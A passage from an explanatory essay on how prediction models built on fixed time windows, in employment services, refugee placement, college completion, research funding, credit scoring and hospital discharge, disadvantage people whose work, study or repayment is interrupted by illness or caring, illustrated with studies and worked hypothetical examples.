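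Kern and colleagues trained several kinds of model on German employment records. The models were about equally accurate but differed considerably in how they treated women and non-Germans, and they tended to widen existing differences between groups. Bach and colleagues found that the choice of profiling method also changed which individuals counted as high-risk. An employment service could therefore choose a model for its accuracy and unintentionally determine which groups it would help.

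Such choices matter more when predictions are weak. The reconstructed AMAS model scored 0.65 on the version of the concordance index for yes-or-no labels, where guessing would score 0.5. Achterhold and colleagues describe this result as consistent with comparable systems.

The Flemish and German results contain little about carers, but the Flemish finding on disability concerns people whose working lives are often interrupted. A disabled jobseeker wrongly rated high-risk gets unneeded support in a system that offers high-risk jobseekers early help, but could have lost support under AMAS.

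### Paying people for quick results

Even without software, staff can favour people who are likely to find work quickly if their funding depends on results. From 1983, local centres in the United States trained disadvantaged people under the Job Training Partnership Act. The government rewarded centres partly for how many trainees were in work when they left the programme or about three months later. This gave centres a reason to choose applicants who would have found work soon anyway, a practice known as cream-skimming.

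*The Performance of Performance Standards* (2002), by the economists James Heckman, Carolyn Heinrich and Jeffrey Smith, found that centres did respond to these incentives. The short-term measures were only weakly related to how much the training helped people in the long run, and sometimes negatively. But the paper also found that cream-skimming itself had little effect on the programme's overall efficiency. An earlier study of a centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, by Heckman, Smith and Christopher Taber, found that staff tended to favour the most disadvantaged applicants despite the incentives. Software trained to maximise the same measure would not favour these applicants unless its designers built that in.

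Britain's Work Programme, which began in 2011, paid private and charitable providers mainly when long-term unemployed people had spent several months in work. The government knew that providers might neglect difficult cases, so it offered larger payments for groups it expected to be harder to place, defined largely by the benefit a person was claiming. In *Support for All in the UK Work Programme?*, published in 2014, James Rees, Adam Whitworth and Elle Carter found that providers still concentrated on the people closest to getting a job and "parked" others, giving them little help.

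Even when payments are higher for a whole group, providers still have an incentive to favour the people in it who are likely to find work soonest. If Tom and Ines had been in the same payment group, a provider would have earned the same for placing either of them but would probably have been paid sooner for Tom. Paying more for people with caring duties would have helped Ines only if those duties had been used to assign her payment group.

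### Placing refugees by early employment

Displacement has usually interrupted refugees' working lives, and some need time to learn a language or requalify before they can return to their occupation. In the United States, resettlement agencies decide where many refugees first live, and they record whether those refugees have a job 90 days after arrival. Two research teams used this outcome to build software that recommends where to settle refugees.

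*Improving Refugee Integration Through Data-Driven Algorithmic Assignment* (Kirk Bansak, Jeremy Ferwerda and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that predicts each refugee's chance of employment in each available place, then assigns people to maximise total expected employment within each place's capacity. Narges Ahani, Tommy Andersson and colleagues developed another system, Annie Moore, with the resettlement agency HIAS. *Placement Optimization in Refugee Resettlement* (2021) reports that it raised short-run employment by 22–38% in tests on past data.

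Maximising a total can leave people who need longer to find work with the places nobody else needs. Suppose two refugees, Amal and Leila, are going to two cities with room for one each. Amal can start work at once, while Leila is a nurse who needs a year or more to get a licence.

| Chance of employment | Amal, city A | Amal, city B | Leila, city A | Leila, city B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 90 days | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
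| After three years | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

With a 90-day target, the software sends Amal to city A and Leila to city B, because only Amal's early chances depend on where she goes. With a three-year target, it does the reverse, and the expected number employed after three years rises from 1.2 to 1.6. Leila's chances are much better in city A than in city B, but the difference appears only after the first 90 days.

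Bansak and colleagues present their method as flexible and do not claim that early employment is the only outcome worth pursuing. In Switzerland, where official records followed people for long enough, they tested it on employment in the third year after arrival. The estimated gain over existing placements was about 70%, compared with about 40% for 90-day employment in the United States. The Swiss test shows that the method can work with a longer horizon, but the two countries differ in too many ways to conclude that a longer horizon produces larger gains.

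## How does time to completion count against students and researchers who stop and return?

In the refugee example, the length of the window decided which city Leila went to. Official figures show how much the window matters in education too. American colleges report the share of students who finish within 100%, 150% and 200% of the normal time for their course, according to *Measuring Student Success In IPEDS*, a guide from NCES, the US government's education statistics office. For a four-year degree, these windows are four, six and eight years. Ruth, who took five, would miss the first but finish within the other two.

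The graduation rates cover only students who start full-time and have never been to college before. NCES's *Postsecondary Outcomes for Nontraditional and Traditional Undergraduate Students* (2024) reports that 59% of the 6.4 million people who entered college in 2014–15 fell outside that group. Students who start in the group stay in it even if they go part-time, drop out or transfer. Colleges may remove someone only for death, total and permanent disability, service in the armed forces or with a federal foreign aid agency, or an official church mission. They can therefore leave out a student who goes on a two-year mission, but not one who spends a year with a sick father or having chemotherapy. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln removed only eight students from its 2018 cohort and kept 4,234, according to its *Graduation Rates*.

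Students who return to a different college and graduate there may not count as graduates in either college's graduation rate. If Ruth had gone back to a college nearer her father and graduated there, her first college would have reported no degree for her. The second college would have left her out of its graduation rate because she had been to college before.

NCES also collects a broader measure that includes part-time and returning students. The table gives the percentage of students who had finished at the college they entered. The first two rows cover full-time, first-time students who started in 2017, and the last two cover everyone who started in 2014–15.

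| Students | 4 years | 5 years | 6 years | 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public four-year colleges | 46.1 | 60.1 | 63.4 | – |
| Private non-profit four-year colleges | 56.5 | 66.5 | 68.5 | – |
| All entrants, four-year colleges | 42 | – | 52 | 53 |
| All entrants, two-year colleges | 26 | – | 29 | 31 |

NCES figures show that at public colleges, allowing a fifth year adds 14 percentage points to the graduation rate, and a sixth adds only 3.3. Education Research Report's *Postsecondary Graduation Rates, Outcome Measures, Student Financial Aid, and Admissions* (2024) reports that among full-time, first-time students who started at two-year colleges in 2019, 23% graduated within two years and 40% within four.

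Extending an already long window adds fewer completions, and it does little for part-time students. Among first-time students at two-year colleges, 34% of those who started full-time had finished after four years, compared with 20% of those who started part-time after eight. Some of the part-time starters had transferred, and the colleges did not know what had happened to 56% of the part-time starters. A fixed-window label counts all of these unknown outcomes as failures.

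Counting degrees from any college gives a fairer picture of students who change colleges. The National Student Clearinghouse, a non-profit, holds enrolment records for nearly all American colleges. Its Research Center's *Yearly Progress and Completion* (2025) shows that, counted this way, 61.1% of students who started in 2019 had finished within six years and another 9.0% were still enrolled. Almost a quarter of the students whom a six-year label would mark as failures were therefore still studying.

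### Time away and time studying

The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Time to Degree* (2026) reports both of Ruth's clocks for people who graduated in 2024–25: the elapsed time since they first enrolled, and the "active enrolled time", which leaves out every break in enrolment of more than 123 days. These are the medians for people whose first qualification was a bachelor's degree, from the Clearinghouse's *How Student Pathways Affect Time to Degree*.

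| Breaks | Elapsed years | Enrolled years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0 |
| One | 5.1 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Two | 7.3 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Three | 10.0 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| More than three | 16.3 | 6.0 | 10.3 |

Graduates with one break took 1.4 years longer than those with none, but spent only 0.3 years longer enrolled. Most of the delay was therefore time away, though some was extra study, perhaps because people had to repeat courses or returned part-time. The typical graduate with two breaks spent 4.3 years enrolled but would still have missed a six-year window.

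Enrolled time only roughly approximates the active clock, because it counts a half-time year as a full year. A slowdown like Dev's therefore looks like slow learning. The figures also cover only people who finished, so they cannot show how much a break lowers the chance of finishing.

That effect may be large. *More Than a Million Stop-Outs Returned to School in 2024–25* (Whitford, 2026) reports that nearly 38 million working-age Americans have some college education but no qualification, and that just over a million of them returned in 2024–25. That is roughly 3%. Colleges are often right when they predict poor completion rates for people who leave, but they make a mistake if they treat those who have already returned as if they were still away.

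Breaks also account for differences in time to degree between groups. According to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, it varied by sex, race and neighbourhood income among graduates who had taken breaks, but hardly at all among those who had not.

### From a label to a decision

Suppose the University of Nebraska–Lincoln trained a model to predict graduation within four years. Of its 2018 cohort, 2,104 students would be labelled 1 and 2,130 would be labelled 0. But 729 of the students labelled 0, about a third, graduated in the following two years. Some had been away, while others had changed subject or failed courses.

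Colleges use such predictions in admissions, budgeting and student support. *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 89% of nearly 1,000 colleges and universities said they had invested in predictive analytics. That figure covers any investment, so it doesn't show how many colleges use a model to make decisions about individual students.

A low score could help or harm Ruth, as it could Ines. It might prompt an adviser to call her, but an admissions office could use it to refuse her a place, or an adviser could use it to steer her towards an easier subject. The American Educational Research Association's release *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased* warns of both harms.

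Steering is the hardest of these uses to classify because it happens in an advising session and looks like support. In 2021 the news outlet The Markup reported that advising software from EAB showed staff a risk score for each student, and that some universities' models used race as a predictor. An adviser who sees a high risk of not finishing an engineering degree can offer tutoring or suggest another degree. If the score is high because the student spent a year caring for someone, and that year is over, the student doesn't need tutoring or a different degree.

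### What the fairness studies tested

Most published fairness studies of these models compare racial groups. Gándara and colleagues used data from a national survey of people who were in tenth grade in 2002, and kept only those who had attended a four-year college. They trained several kinds of model to predict whether each person had a bachelor's degree eight years after they were due to finish high school.

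Among students who earned a degree, the models wrongly predicted failure for 21% of Latinx, 19% of Black, 12% of White and 6% of Asian students, according to *Algorithmic Bias Continues to Impact Minoritized Students* in Diverse: Issues In Higher Education. Among those who did not earn a degree, the models wrongly predicted success for 65% of White students and 33% of Black students. An admissions office using these predictions would have turned away a larger share of the Black students who would have graduated, and a support office would have overlooked a larger share of the White students who needed help. Gándara and colleagues tried several standard techniques for reducing bias, but none removed the differences.

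Bird, Castleman and Song (2025), in *Are algorithms biased in education?*, studied community college students using two models, one predicting course completion and the other degree completion. They found that using either model to target support would have helped too few Black students near the cut-off, which means the models were too optimistic about those students. This result is compatible with the first study's, because the two studies measured different things and a model can do badly on both measures. Gándara and colleagues counted errors among everyone who eventually graduated, and a group with a lower graduation rate will usually have more of its graduates below any cut-off. Bird and colleagues asked whether Black and White students with similar scores had similar prospects.

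In the working-paper version, *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?* (2023), Bird, Castleman and Song trace part of the bias to college records that predicted Black students' success less well, particularly for new students. Old records may also predict success less well for people who return after several years, but this is an inference from the result for new students.

As with career gaps, deleting the variable is not enough. Gándara and colleagues cite research at a large university in which differences in dropout predictions mostly persisted when the models did not use race and similar characteristics.

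None of these studies examines carers or students who were ill separately, or compares people who took a break with people who did not. The *Inside the Black Box* researchers say in Brookings' *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* that similar bias could affect other groups, such as rural or poorer students. Their label also allowed a fairly long time to finish. Someone who started college straight after high school and took two years out would still have had six years to study, so the study could not have shown how a four-year label would affect that person.

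### When funding depends on finishing on time

Colleges paid for quick graduates have the same incentive as job-training centres to select the people most likely to succeed. Many American states base part of their college funding on results, usually including the number of degrees awarded and sometimes how quickly students earn them. In 2018, for example, Florida replaced the six-year graduation rate in its university funding formula with the four-year rate.

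Paul Umbricht, Frank Fernandez and Justin Ortagus studied Indiana's scheme in *An Examination of the (Un)Intended Consequences of Performance Funding in Higher Education* (2017). They found that it did not increase the number of graduates, but that public universities admitted a smaller share of applicants, became more selective and enrolled a less diverse group of students. In 2020 Ortagus and three other researchers reviewed studies of such schemes across the United States. They found that the schemes typically had little or no effect on retention and graduation, and they found strong evidence that colleges had restricted access and manipulated the measures.

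This evidence covers performance funding in general, and formulas combine several measures, so it is hard to say how much of the extra selectivity came from rewarding speed. The studies also tracked race, income and test scores, which colleges record, but not caring responsibilities or illness. A college that wanted quick graduates would have most reason to avoid part-time and older applicants. According to Clearinghouse figures, 34.1% of students who started part-time completed within six years, compared with 67.1% of those who started full-time.

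Managers can also improve a rate by changing who is in the cohort. In 2016 the student newspaper at Mount St. Mary's University in Maryland reported that the president had wanted to use a survey of new students to identify those likely to leave. He hoped that 20 to 25 of them would go before the university fixed its official count, so that they would not lower its retention rate. The university could have used the same predictions to direct help to struggling students. The plan fell through and he resigned.

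### Output per year since the doctorate

Universities and funders often make a similar calculation for researchers, comparing what they have published with their career age, usually the number of years since their doctorate or first paper. In 2005 the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index, which is 16 for someone with 16 papers that have each been cited at least 16 times. To compare people at different career stages, he divided it by the years since their first paper.

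A researcher with an h-index of 16 after ten years scores 1.6 when the index is divided by years, or 2.0 if two years away are excluded. That correction is probably a little too generous, because her earlier papers kept collecting citations while she was away. The opposite problem arises when a panel counts only recent papers. Journals take months or years to publish, so the drop in publications caused by a break can appear after the researcher has returned, when nothing in her current employment explains it.

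A short window can also miss some people's most productive years. Scott Kim and Petra Moser, in *Women in Science* (2021), linked the biographies of about 83,000 American scientists from 1956 to their patents and publications. Most scientists' productivity peaked in their mid-thirties, but mothers became more productive after 35 and remained so through their forties and fifties. Among academic scientists, 27% of mothers got tenure, a permanent post, compared with 48% of fathers and 46% of women without children. Mothers in the 1950s also faced open discrimination, so timing was only one possible cause of the tenure gap.

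### How funders extend the deadline

Many grants for early-career researchers are open only for a set number of years after the doctorate. Funders extend that period for interruptions, but they count the interruptions differently. The table summarises the rules of four large funders in the mid-2020s.

| Funder and scheme | Usual limit | Children | Illness and other care |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Research Council, Starting Grant | 7 years | 18 months per child for mothers; documented leave for fathers | Documented leave of more than 90 days, including for a close relative's illness |
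| US National Institutes of Health, early-stage investigator status | 10 years | One year for a birth | Decided case by case |
| Australian Research Council, Discovery Early Career Researcher Award | 5 years | Two years per child for the main carer | Length of the interruption |
| UK Research and Innovation, Future Leaders Fellowships | None | No extension needed | No extension needed |

A mother who took six months off for each of two children would gain three years under the European rule and, if she was the main carer, four under the Australian one. A father who took the same leave would gain one year under the European rule. Flat allowances account for the fact that a small child slows research long after formal leave ends, and mothers don't have to document the slowdown. But the European allowance depends on the parent's sex, so a father who was the main carer and took little formal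 leave would get little credit for that care. Illness generally requires more paperwork than birth, and a condition that halves someone's working capacity without putting them on leave is hard to fit into rules based on absence.

An extension lets a researcher apply, but reviewers who divide her papers by calendar years will still mark her down for the same gap. The Australian Research Council therefore asks reviewers to assess applicants' output relative to their opportunities, which leaves each reviewer to decide how many papers an applicant should have produced in a year of part-time work.

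### Who gains from a longer tenure clock

American research universities usually give assistant professors about six or seven years to earn tenure. Many stop the clock for new parents by adding a year. In *Equal but Inequitable* (2018), Heather Antecol, Kelly Bedard and Jenna Stearns studied how this policy affected assistant professors hired by the top 50 American economics departments between 1980 and 2005. Universities introduced the policy at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in tenure rates at universities that had adopted it with changes at those that had not.

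Where both mothers and fathers could have the extra time, men became more likely to get tenure at their first university and women less likely. Previously, a little under 30% of each had done so. In the 2016 working-paper version, men's rate rose by 19 percentage points and women's fell by 22. Those estimates would leave women's rate below 10%, so the direction of the result deserves more confidence than its exact size, particularly as women were a minority of those hired. Anyone who later got tenure elsewhere also counts as not having got it.

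Men at universities with the policy published more papers in the leading economics journals, but women did not, probably because fathers could use more of the extra year for research. Suppose a new baby takes a full year of research time from a mother and three months from a father, and the usual deadline is six years. With the extra year, the mother has six years for research and the father has six years and nine months.

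| Assistant professor | Years of research, no extension | Years of research, one-year extension |
|---|---|---|
| Mother | 5 | 6 |
| Father | 5.75 | 6.75 |
| Woman without children | 6 | 6 |

The gap between the mother and the father is 0.75 years in both columns, but the extension moves the father ahead of the woman without children. If departments compare candidates with one another, or expect more from everyone as the strongest records improve, she can be denied tenure because of a policy she never used. A man without children would also fall behind the father, so the example explains the fall in women's tenure rate only if enough men used the policy to outweigh this. Antecol and colleagues observed publications and tenure decisions, but not the committees' reasoning, so this explanation is an inference.

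Later research mostly tests the mechanism, and no well-known study has repeated the comparison across a range of other disciplines. Kyle Myers and colleagues surveyed about 4,500 scientists in the United States and Europe early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when many universities were offering every assistant professor an extra year. Having a child aged five or under was associated with a 17% larger fall in research time, and being a woman with a 5% larger fall. The same extension therefore had to make up for different amounts of lost time.

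An earlier study by Colleen Manchester, Lisa Leslie and Amit Kramer, *Is the Clock Still Ticking?* (2013), looks more favourable. At one American university, staff who had stopped their clocks for family reasons were no less likely to be promoted than colleagues who had not, though they were paid less afterwards. This is consistent with the result for economists, because comparing the two groups would miss any harm to the colleagues who had not used an extension.

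The effect may also be smaller now. *The Unequal Impact of Parenthood in Academia* (Morgan et al., 2021), a survey of 3,064 academics in computer science, history and business, found that parenthood explained most of the difference in productivity between men and women, because mothers published less in the years after a birth. This penalty appeared to have shrunk over time. If mothers now lose less research time relative to fathers than they did between 1980 and 2005, an equal extension would give fathers less of an advantage.

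## How do repayment models treat borrowers whose income is interrupted?

Most loan payments are due every month whether or not the borrower is earning, and credit scores mainly predict who will miss them. VantageScore's *What Are Credit Scores Actually Designed to Do?* explains that scores based on credit files predict whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on any obligation in the next 24 months. This is a fixed-window label, but here a 1 means the bad outcome. The label does not depend on the amount owed, so falling behind on a store card can count as much as falling behind on a mortgage.

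Sofia, an imaginary borrower, takes out a four-year, $12,000 loan at 1% interest a month, with monthly payments of $316. She pays on time for a year, then falls seriously ill and misses the next four payments. She returns to work in month 17. Her lender moves the four missed payments to the end of the loan without charging extra interest, and she pays them all.

Hana and Paul borrow on the same terms and pay on time for a year. Hana then cuts her working hours to care for her son and pays half of each instalment until she clears the debt. Paul stops paying for good, and a year later the lender recovers a fifth of what he owed.

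| | Sofia | Hana | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days late within 12 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 days late within 24 months | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Time to first default | 16 months | 19 months | 16 months |
| Time to full repayment | 52 months | 84 months | Never |
| Lender's loss | $370 | $1,430 | $7,830 |
| Loss as a share of the debt at month 12 | 4% | 15% | 82% |

Each loss is the difference between what the person pays after month 12 and what the original schedule required, with later payments discounted at the loan's own rate. If Sofia's lender had charged interest for the four months, it would have lost nothing on this measure. The 24-month label is 1 for both Sofia and Paul, even though Paul's default costs 21 times as much.

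A longer window reduced the penalty for an interruption for jobseekers, but it increases the penalty for borrowers. It allows more time for an illness to cause a default, and that default still counts if the borrower recovers. The count of days late also uses elapsed time. If the lender had not rescheduled Sofia's missed payments, each new payment would normally have gone towards the oldest one outstanding, so she would have stayed four months behind even if she made every later payment on time.

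### How one illness counts twice

The American company FICO builds its scores by comparing people's credit files at two dates 24 months apart, according to its *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2*. The model's inputs come from the earlier file, and FICO classes each person as a good or bad payer based on their payments between the two dates. If Sofia falls ill and misses payments in that period, she becomes an example of a bad payer, and the model learns to give lower scores to people whose files looked like hers before she was ill. When she later applies for a car loan, those missed payments are inputs that lower her own score.

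Late payments can stay on an American credit file for seven years. Sofia's would remain until about month 100, four years after she had paid off the loan. Their effect on her score would fade before then, though sometimes slowly. In 2011 FICO estimated that someone with a score of 780 who fell 90 days behind on a mortgage would need about seven years to recover it fully, while someone who started at 680 would need about nine months. The person with the better record has more points to regain, so a first lapse can do the most lasting damage to someone who had always paid on time.

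FICO can train its model only on people with some repayment history during the two-year period it studies. Someone who spent those two years in prison with no open accounts would not be in the data.

### Modelling the time to default

Some lenders use survival models to predict when a borrower is likely to default, as well as whether they will. *Discrete-Time Survival Modelling with Dynamic Industrial Graphs for Mortgage Credit Risk* (2026) describes a typical design. Each loan has one row of data per month, marked 0 until the borrower defaults and 1 in the month they do. Early repayment is a competing event for default, and a loan that is paid off early has no rows after that month.

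If default means being 90 days late, Sofia's record is fifteen 0s and a 1, the same as Paul's. The record ends there, so the model gets no data on the 36 payments she makes after her illness.

Botha, Verster and Scheepers (2025), in *Exploring different subtypes of recurrent event Cox-regression models*, note that most survival studies of credit have this limitation, although borrowers often recover and can default again. They compared a model of first defaults with two models that also use what happens after a recovery, Andersen–Gill and Prentice–Williams–Peterson. Suppose Sofia's lender counts her as recovered at the end of month 22, after six months of normal payments. The Andersen–Gill model keeps counting time from the start of the loan, so her second period of good standing lasts from month 22 to month 52. It also assumes that the underlying risk at a given loan age is the same before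 and after a default. The Prentice–Williams–Peterson model restarts the count at zero when she recovers and estimates a separate underlying risk for people who have already recovered once.

On South African mortgages, the model with the restarted clock did about as well as the model of first defaults, and the model with the continuous clock did worse. Including recoveries therefore brought little overall improvement. But the measures covered whole sets of loans, so they could hide errors for the smaller number of borrowers who had recovered.

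The lender also has to decide when a borrower has recovered from default. Botha, Gabru and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving the term-structure of loan write-off risk under IFRS 9*, required six months without a default. They cite a simulation by Wood and Powell in which varying this period from one to twelve months substantially changed the estimated risk of repossession. A long period prevents the lender from counting one continuing problem as several defaults, but it can also keep someone with a recurring illness in default for years if she falls behind again before each period ends.

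### How many borrowers recover

Banks already separate recovery from permanent loss when they estimate what a default will cost. A common method multiplies the probability that the bank will write off some of the debt by the share it loses when it does. If three quarters of borrowers in default recovered and the bank lost 82% of the debt on the rest, as it did with Paul, the expected loss would be 0.25 × 0.82, or 21% of the debt. Banks typically record a full recovery as a loss of zero, so Sofia cost nothing in this calculation, although the credit score's label classes her as a bad payer.

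Three quarters may be realistic for home loans. The same write-off study cites anecdotal evidence that about 70–80% of resolved mortgage defaults end in full recovery. That figure excludes unresolved cases, so the share among all defaults will be lower if recoveries take less time than repossessions. Unsecured loans like Sofia's may have a very different rate.

Recovery can also be slow. Fenech and colleagues studied American businesses that had defaulted on loans and found that the rate of recovery peaked 23 months after default. A lender that judged the outcome after a year would have missed many of those recoveries.

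There is good evidence that lost income causes many defaults. Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel, in *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?* (2023), studied defaults by American homeowners who owed more than their homes were worth. They attributed 70% of these defaults solely to adverse life events that left the homeowners short of money, 6% solely to the fall in the home's value, and 24% to the two together. Their method does not show how many of the life events were illnesses, or how many were temporary.

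Illness can reduce income for longer than Sofia's four months. In *The Economic Consequences of Hospital Admissions* (2018), Carlos Dobkin, Amy Finkelstein and colleagues found that insured Americans in their fifties were still earning roughly a fifth less three years after going into hospital. The same researchers estimated that hospital admissions caused about 4% of bankruptcies among adults under 65. That figure excludes illnesses treated outside hospital and missed payments that never led to bankruptcy, so we can learn little from it about people like Sofia. There is even less evidence on childbirth. Mothers' earnings often fall after a birth, but that alone doesn't show how many mothers fall behind on their debts or how soon they catch up.

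### When missed payments counted as payments

The CARES Act of March 2020 changed how US lenders recorded missed payments during the COVID-19 pandemic. If a lender agreed to let a borrower pause or reduce payments, it had to keep reporting the account as up to date, provided it had been up to date beforehand. If the account was already in arrears, the lender could keep reporting it that way but could not report it as further behind. If Sofia had fallen ill that spring and agreed a pause, her file would have shown four months in good standing, and the 24-month label would have been 0.

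Susan Cherry, Erica Jiang and colleagues estimated in *Government and Private Household Debt Relief during COVID-19* (2021) that more than 70 million Americans entered such arrangements between March 2020 and May 2021 and missed $86 billion in payments. The average FICO score rose from 703 to 710 over the first year of the pandemic, even as unemployment soared. Government payments and lower spending also helped people reduce their debts, so the reporting rule explains only part of the rise.

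The rule protected people from marks for a temporary loss of income but also removed information. A model trained on data from those years would learn that people who lost their income mostly stayed in good standing. It could underestimate the risk for similar people in an ordinary year, when no law requires lenders to report missed payments this way.

Federal student loans had a longer pause, and new delinquencies did not return to credit files in large numbers until early 2025. That March, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that a new student-loan delinquency of at least 90 days would cut a score of 760 or more by 171 points on average, and a score below 620 by 87. Many of these borrowers had already been short of money for some time when reporting resumed and their scores fell.

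### Why lenders penalise delay

Delay costs lenders money even when borrowers eventually pay. Sofia's lender has to fund her loan for longer, and its staff have to contact her and arrange the new schedule. The lender may also have to set aside more money for possible losses. Under IFRS 9, an international accounting standard, a bank provides for the losses it expects over the next 12 months while a loan is sound, but over the loan's remaining life once the risk has risen significantly (Botha and Verster, 2025, *Approaches for modelling the term-structure of default risk under IFRS 9*). The larger provision can reduce the bank's reported profit for a time, even if the borrower goes on to repay everything.

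In month 16, the lender cannot tell whether Sofia will turn out like Paul, so it has good reason to treat both as risky. Once she has repaid the whole loan, her missed payments are much weaker evidence that she will default on the next one.

Past defaults help predict future ones, and hiding them can hurt people who have never missed a payment. In 2012 Chile barred its credit bureaus from reporting defaults for 2.8 million people. Andres Liberman, Christopher Neilson and colleagues studied the results in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (2018). People who now looked safer borrowed 11.8% more. Those who now looked riskier, because lenders could no longer distinguish them from defaulters, borrowed 6.4% less, and poorer people with clean but short records were most affected. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%. This is a strong argument against deleting every default, but the reform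 did not test keeping defaults on record while also showing which borrowers had recovered.

A single negative mark on a credit record is also a poor summary of someone's risk. In 2011 FICO told American regulators that a list of "derogatory factors" in a borrower's history could not replace a full credit score for judging mortgage risk. FICO sells credit scores, so it stood to benefit from that conclusion.

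A lender could check whether a penalty exceeds the risk by comparing later losses among people with the same score. Suppose it lost 3 cents per dollar lent to people who had missed payments while ill and then paid on time for two years, and 6 cents per dollar lent to everyone else with that score. The score would overstate the risk of lending to the people who had been ill. If the lender lost 6 cents per dollar on both groups, the score would be an accurate forecast of loss, even though the illness was nobody's fault. The lender would have to measure losses in money, because counting 90-day delinquencies would again treat Sofia and Paul alike. It would also need to know why people had fallen behind, which credit files rarely show, and to lend to some applicants it would normally reject.

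### Regulation B and predictions about parents

American lenders once commonly discounted a wife's income because they expected her to have children and stop working. According to a report from HUD, the US housing department, there had been almost no data to support or refute lenders' assumptions about women's working patterns until shortly before the report was written.

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, now restricts such predictions. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, lenders may not make assumptions or use aggregate statistics about how likely any category of people is to have or raise children, or to have lower or interrupted income as a result. (The CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes the regulation.)

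A learned model is built from aggregate statistics, so the rule can apply to it directly. A lender would probably break the rule if it gave a model data on baby clothes purchases and let it lower buyers' scores because new parents tend to earn less. But the rule concerns predictions about parenthood, not past payments. If Sofia had missed her four payments because of unpaid maternity leave rather than illness, a model could still lower her score for paying late.

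The rule on childbearing is harder to apply to a model that has no input for sex or parenthood but combines age, working hours and spending to predict a fall in income. Such a model may have learned to identify people who are about to have children without anyone at the lender knowing. The rule does not mention intent, but it doesn't specify whether relying on such a pattern counts as using aggregate statistics about parents.

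Regulation B also bars lenders from discounting income because it comes from part-time work, and requires them to judge how reliable it is from the applicant's own circumstances, not from group statistics. A model that deducts points for part-time earnings because part-time workers default more often is hard to reconcile with this rule. If an applicant asks, a lender that uses credit history must also consider information suggesting that the history misrepresents her creditworthiness. Sofia could send hospital records and proof that she had repaid the loan, although the lender would not have to approve her.

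The childbearing rule has no equivalent for illness. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance, among other grounds, but not disability. The Fair Housing Act covers disability, but only for mortgages and other housing-related credit.

#### What changed in 2026

The CFPB proposed major changes to Regulation B in November 2025 and issued the final rule on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. The changes left the wording of the childbearing rule intact but removed the "effects test", under which a neutral practice that did more harm to a protected group could be unlawful even if the lender meant no harm. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* explains that, under the test, a lender could defend such a practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that a less harmful practice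 could not reasonably meet as well.

If mothers were more likely than other borrowers to fall 90 days behind and then recover, they could have argued under the old test that a target based on money lost would serve the lender equally well and harm them less. The regulation now treats neutral criteria as unlawful only if they stand in for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of that characteristic. A lender that simply adopted the standard 90-day label would be unlikely to violate this rule.

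According to the law firm Orrick (2026), industry commenters said the change followed the Act's wording and reduced unnecessary burdens. NCLC, a consumer group, argues that the change contradicts 50 years of consistent interpretation. A case in Washington, DC, seeks to overturn the rule, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group filed another on 29 October 2026 with NCLC among their lawyers, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Borrowers may still be able to use the effects test under some state laws and, for mortgages, under the Fair Housing Act.

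#### Leaving default in the European Union

Under the European Union's Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank must rate a loan as performing again once none of the criteria for default applies. European Banking Authority guidelines require a wait of at least three months first, or a year if the bank has eased the terms at a significant cost to itself. Sofia's lender gave up 4% of the value of her debt, so she would probably have to wait the full year and could leave default in about month 29. Leaving default would affect how much capital the bank must hold, but it would not erase her arrears, and a European lender may still consider them when she next applies for a loan.

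## What happens when health systems predict or reward fast recovery?

Sofia's lender lost $370 while she was recovering. A hospital or health insurer can lose more than that in a day, so both have reason to predict when patients will leave and to reward staff for sending them home sooner. The usual measure is length of stay, the number of days between admission and discharge.

Edith and Frank, two imaginary patients, break a hip on the same day and heal at the same rate. Both are well enough to leave hospital on day 9. Frank's wife drives him home that afternoon. Edith lives alone, up two flights of stairs, and waits until day 21 for someone to arrange carers. She spends nine days recovering and 12 waiting, but a model trained on length of stay learns only that patients like her stay 21 days. Such waits are common. On a typical day in the winter of 2023–24, roughly 13,000 to 14,000 patients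 in hospitals in England no longer needed to be there. They occupied about one bed in seven.

Other people leave nursing homes too early because they can't afford to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study of medical costs as a proxy for need, told the health news outlet STAT that length of stay is "not some biological variable" (Ross and Herman, 2023). It also depends on family support, how accessible people's homes are and what they can pay. A model trained on past stays can therefore overestimate recovery time for people with nobody at home and underestimate it for people who ran out of money.

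Death also shortens a stay. Suppose that of 100 stroke patients, 20 die after five days and the other 80 go home after 20, so the average stay is 17 days. If better treatment saves ten of those who would have died, and they go home after 30 days, the average rises to 19.5. A ward paid for short stays would lose money by saving these patients. Analysts can avoid this distortion by treating death as a competing event for discharge. They also need to account for transfers, because moving to a nursing home ends the hospital stay but not the recovery. A hospital with vacant nursing-home places nearby will look faster than one without.

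### Who gets help to leave

Analysts at the University of Chicago's hospital system built a model to find patients who were likely to go home early, so that case managers could help them with insurance, transport and other obstacles to discharge. Alvin Rajkomar, Michaela Hardt and colleagues describe the plan in *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (2018). Adding patients' postcodes made the predictions more accurate, but people from poorer, mostly Black neighbourhoods tended to stay longer, so the model would have sent case managers mainly to patients from richer, whiter areas. The analysts noticed this before the hospital used the model.

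The plan's aim was sensible because freeing a bed a day early lets the hospital admit another patient. But the model would rank Frank ahead of Edith, even though a case manager could save her up to 12 days and him none. The example shows how the target would have misdirected help, but the hospital never used the model, so it doesn't show how many patients would have been harmed.

### A discharge date from nH Predict

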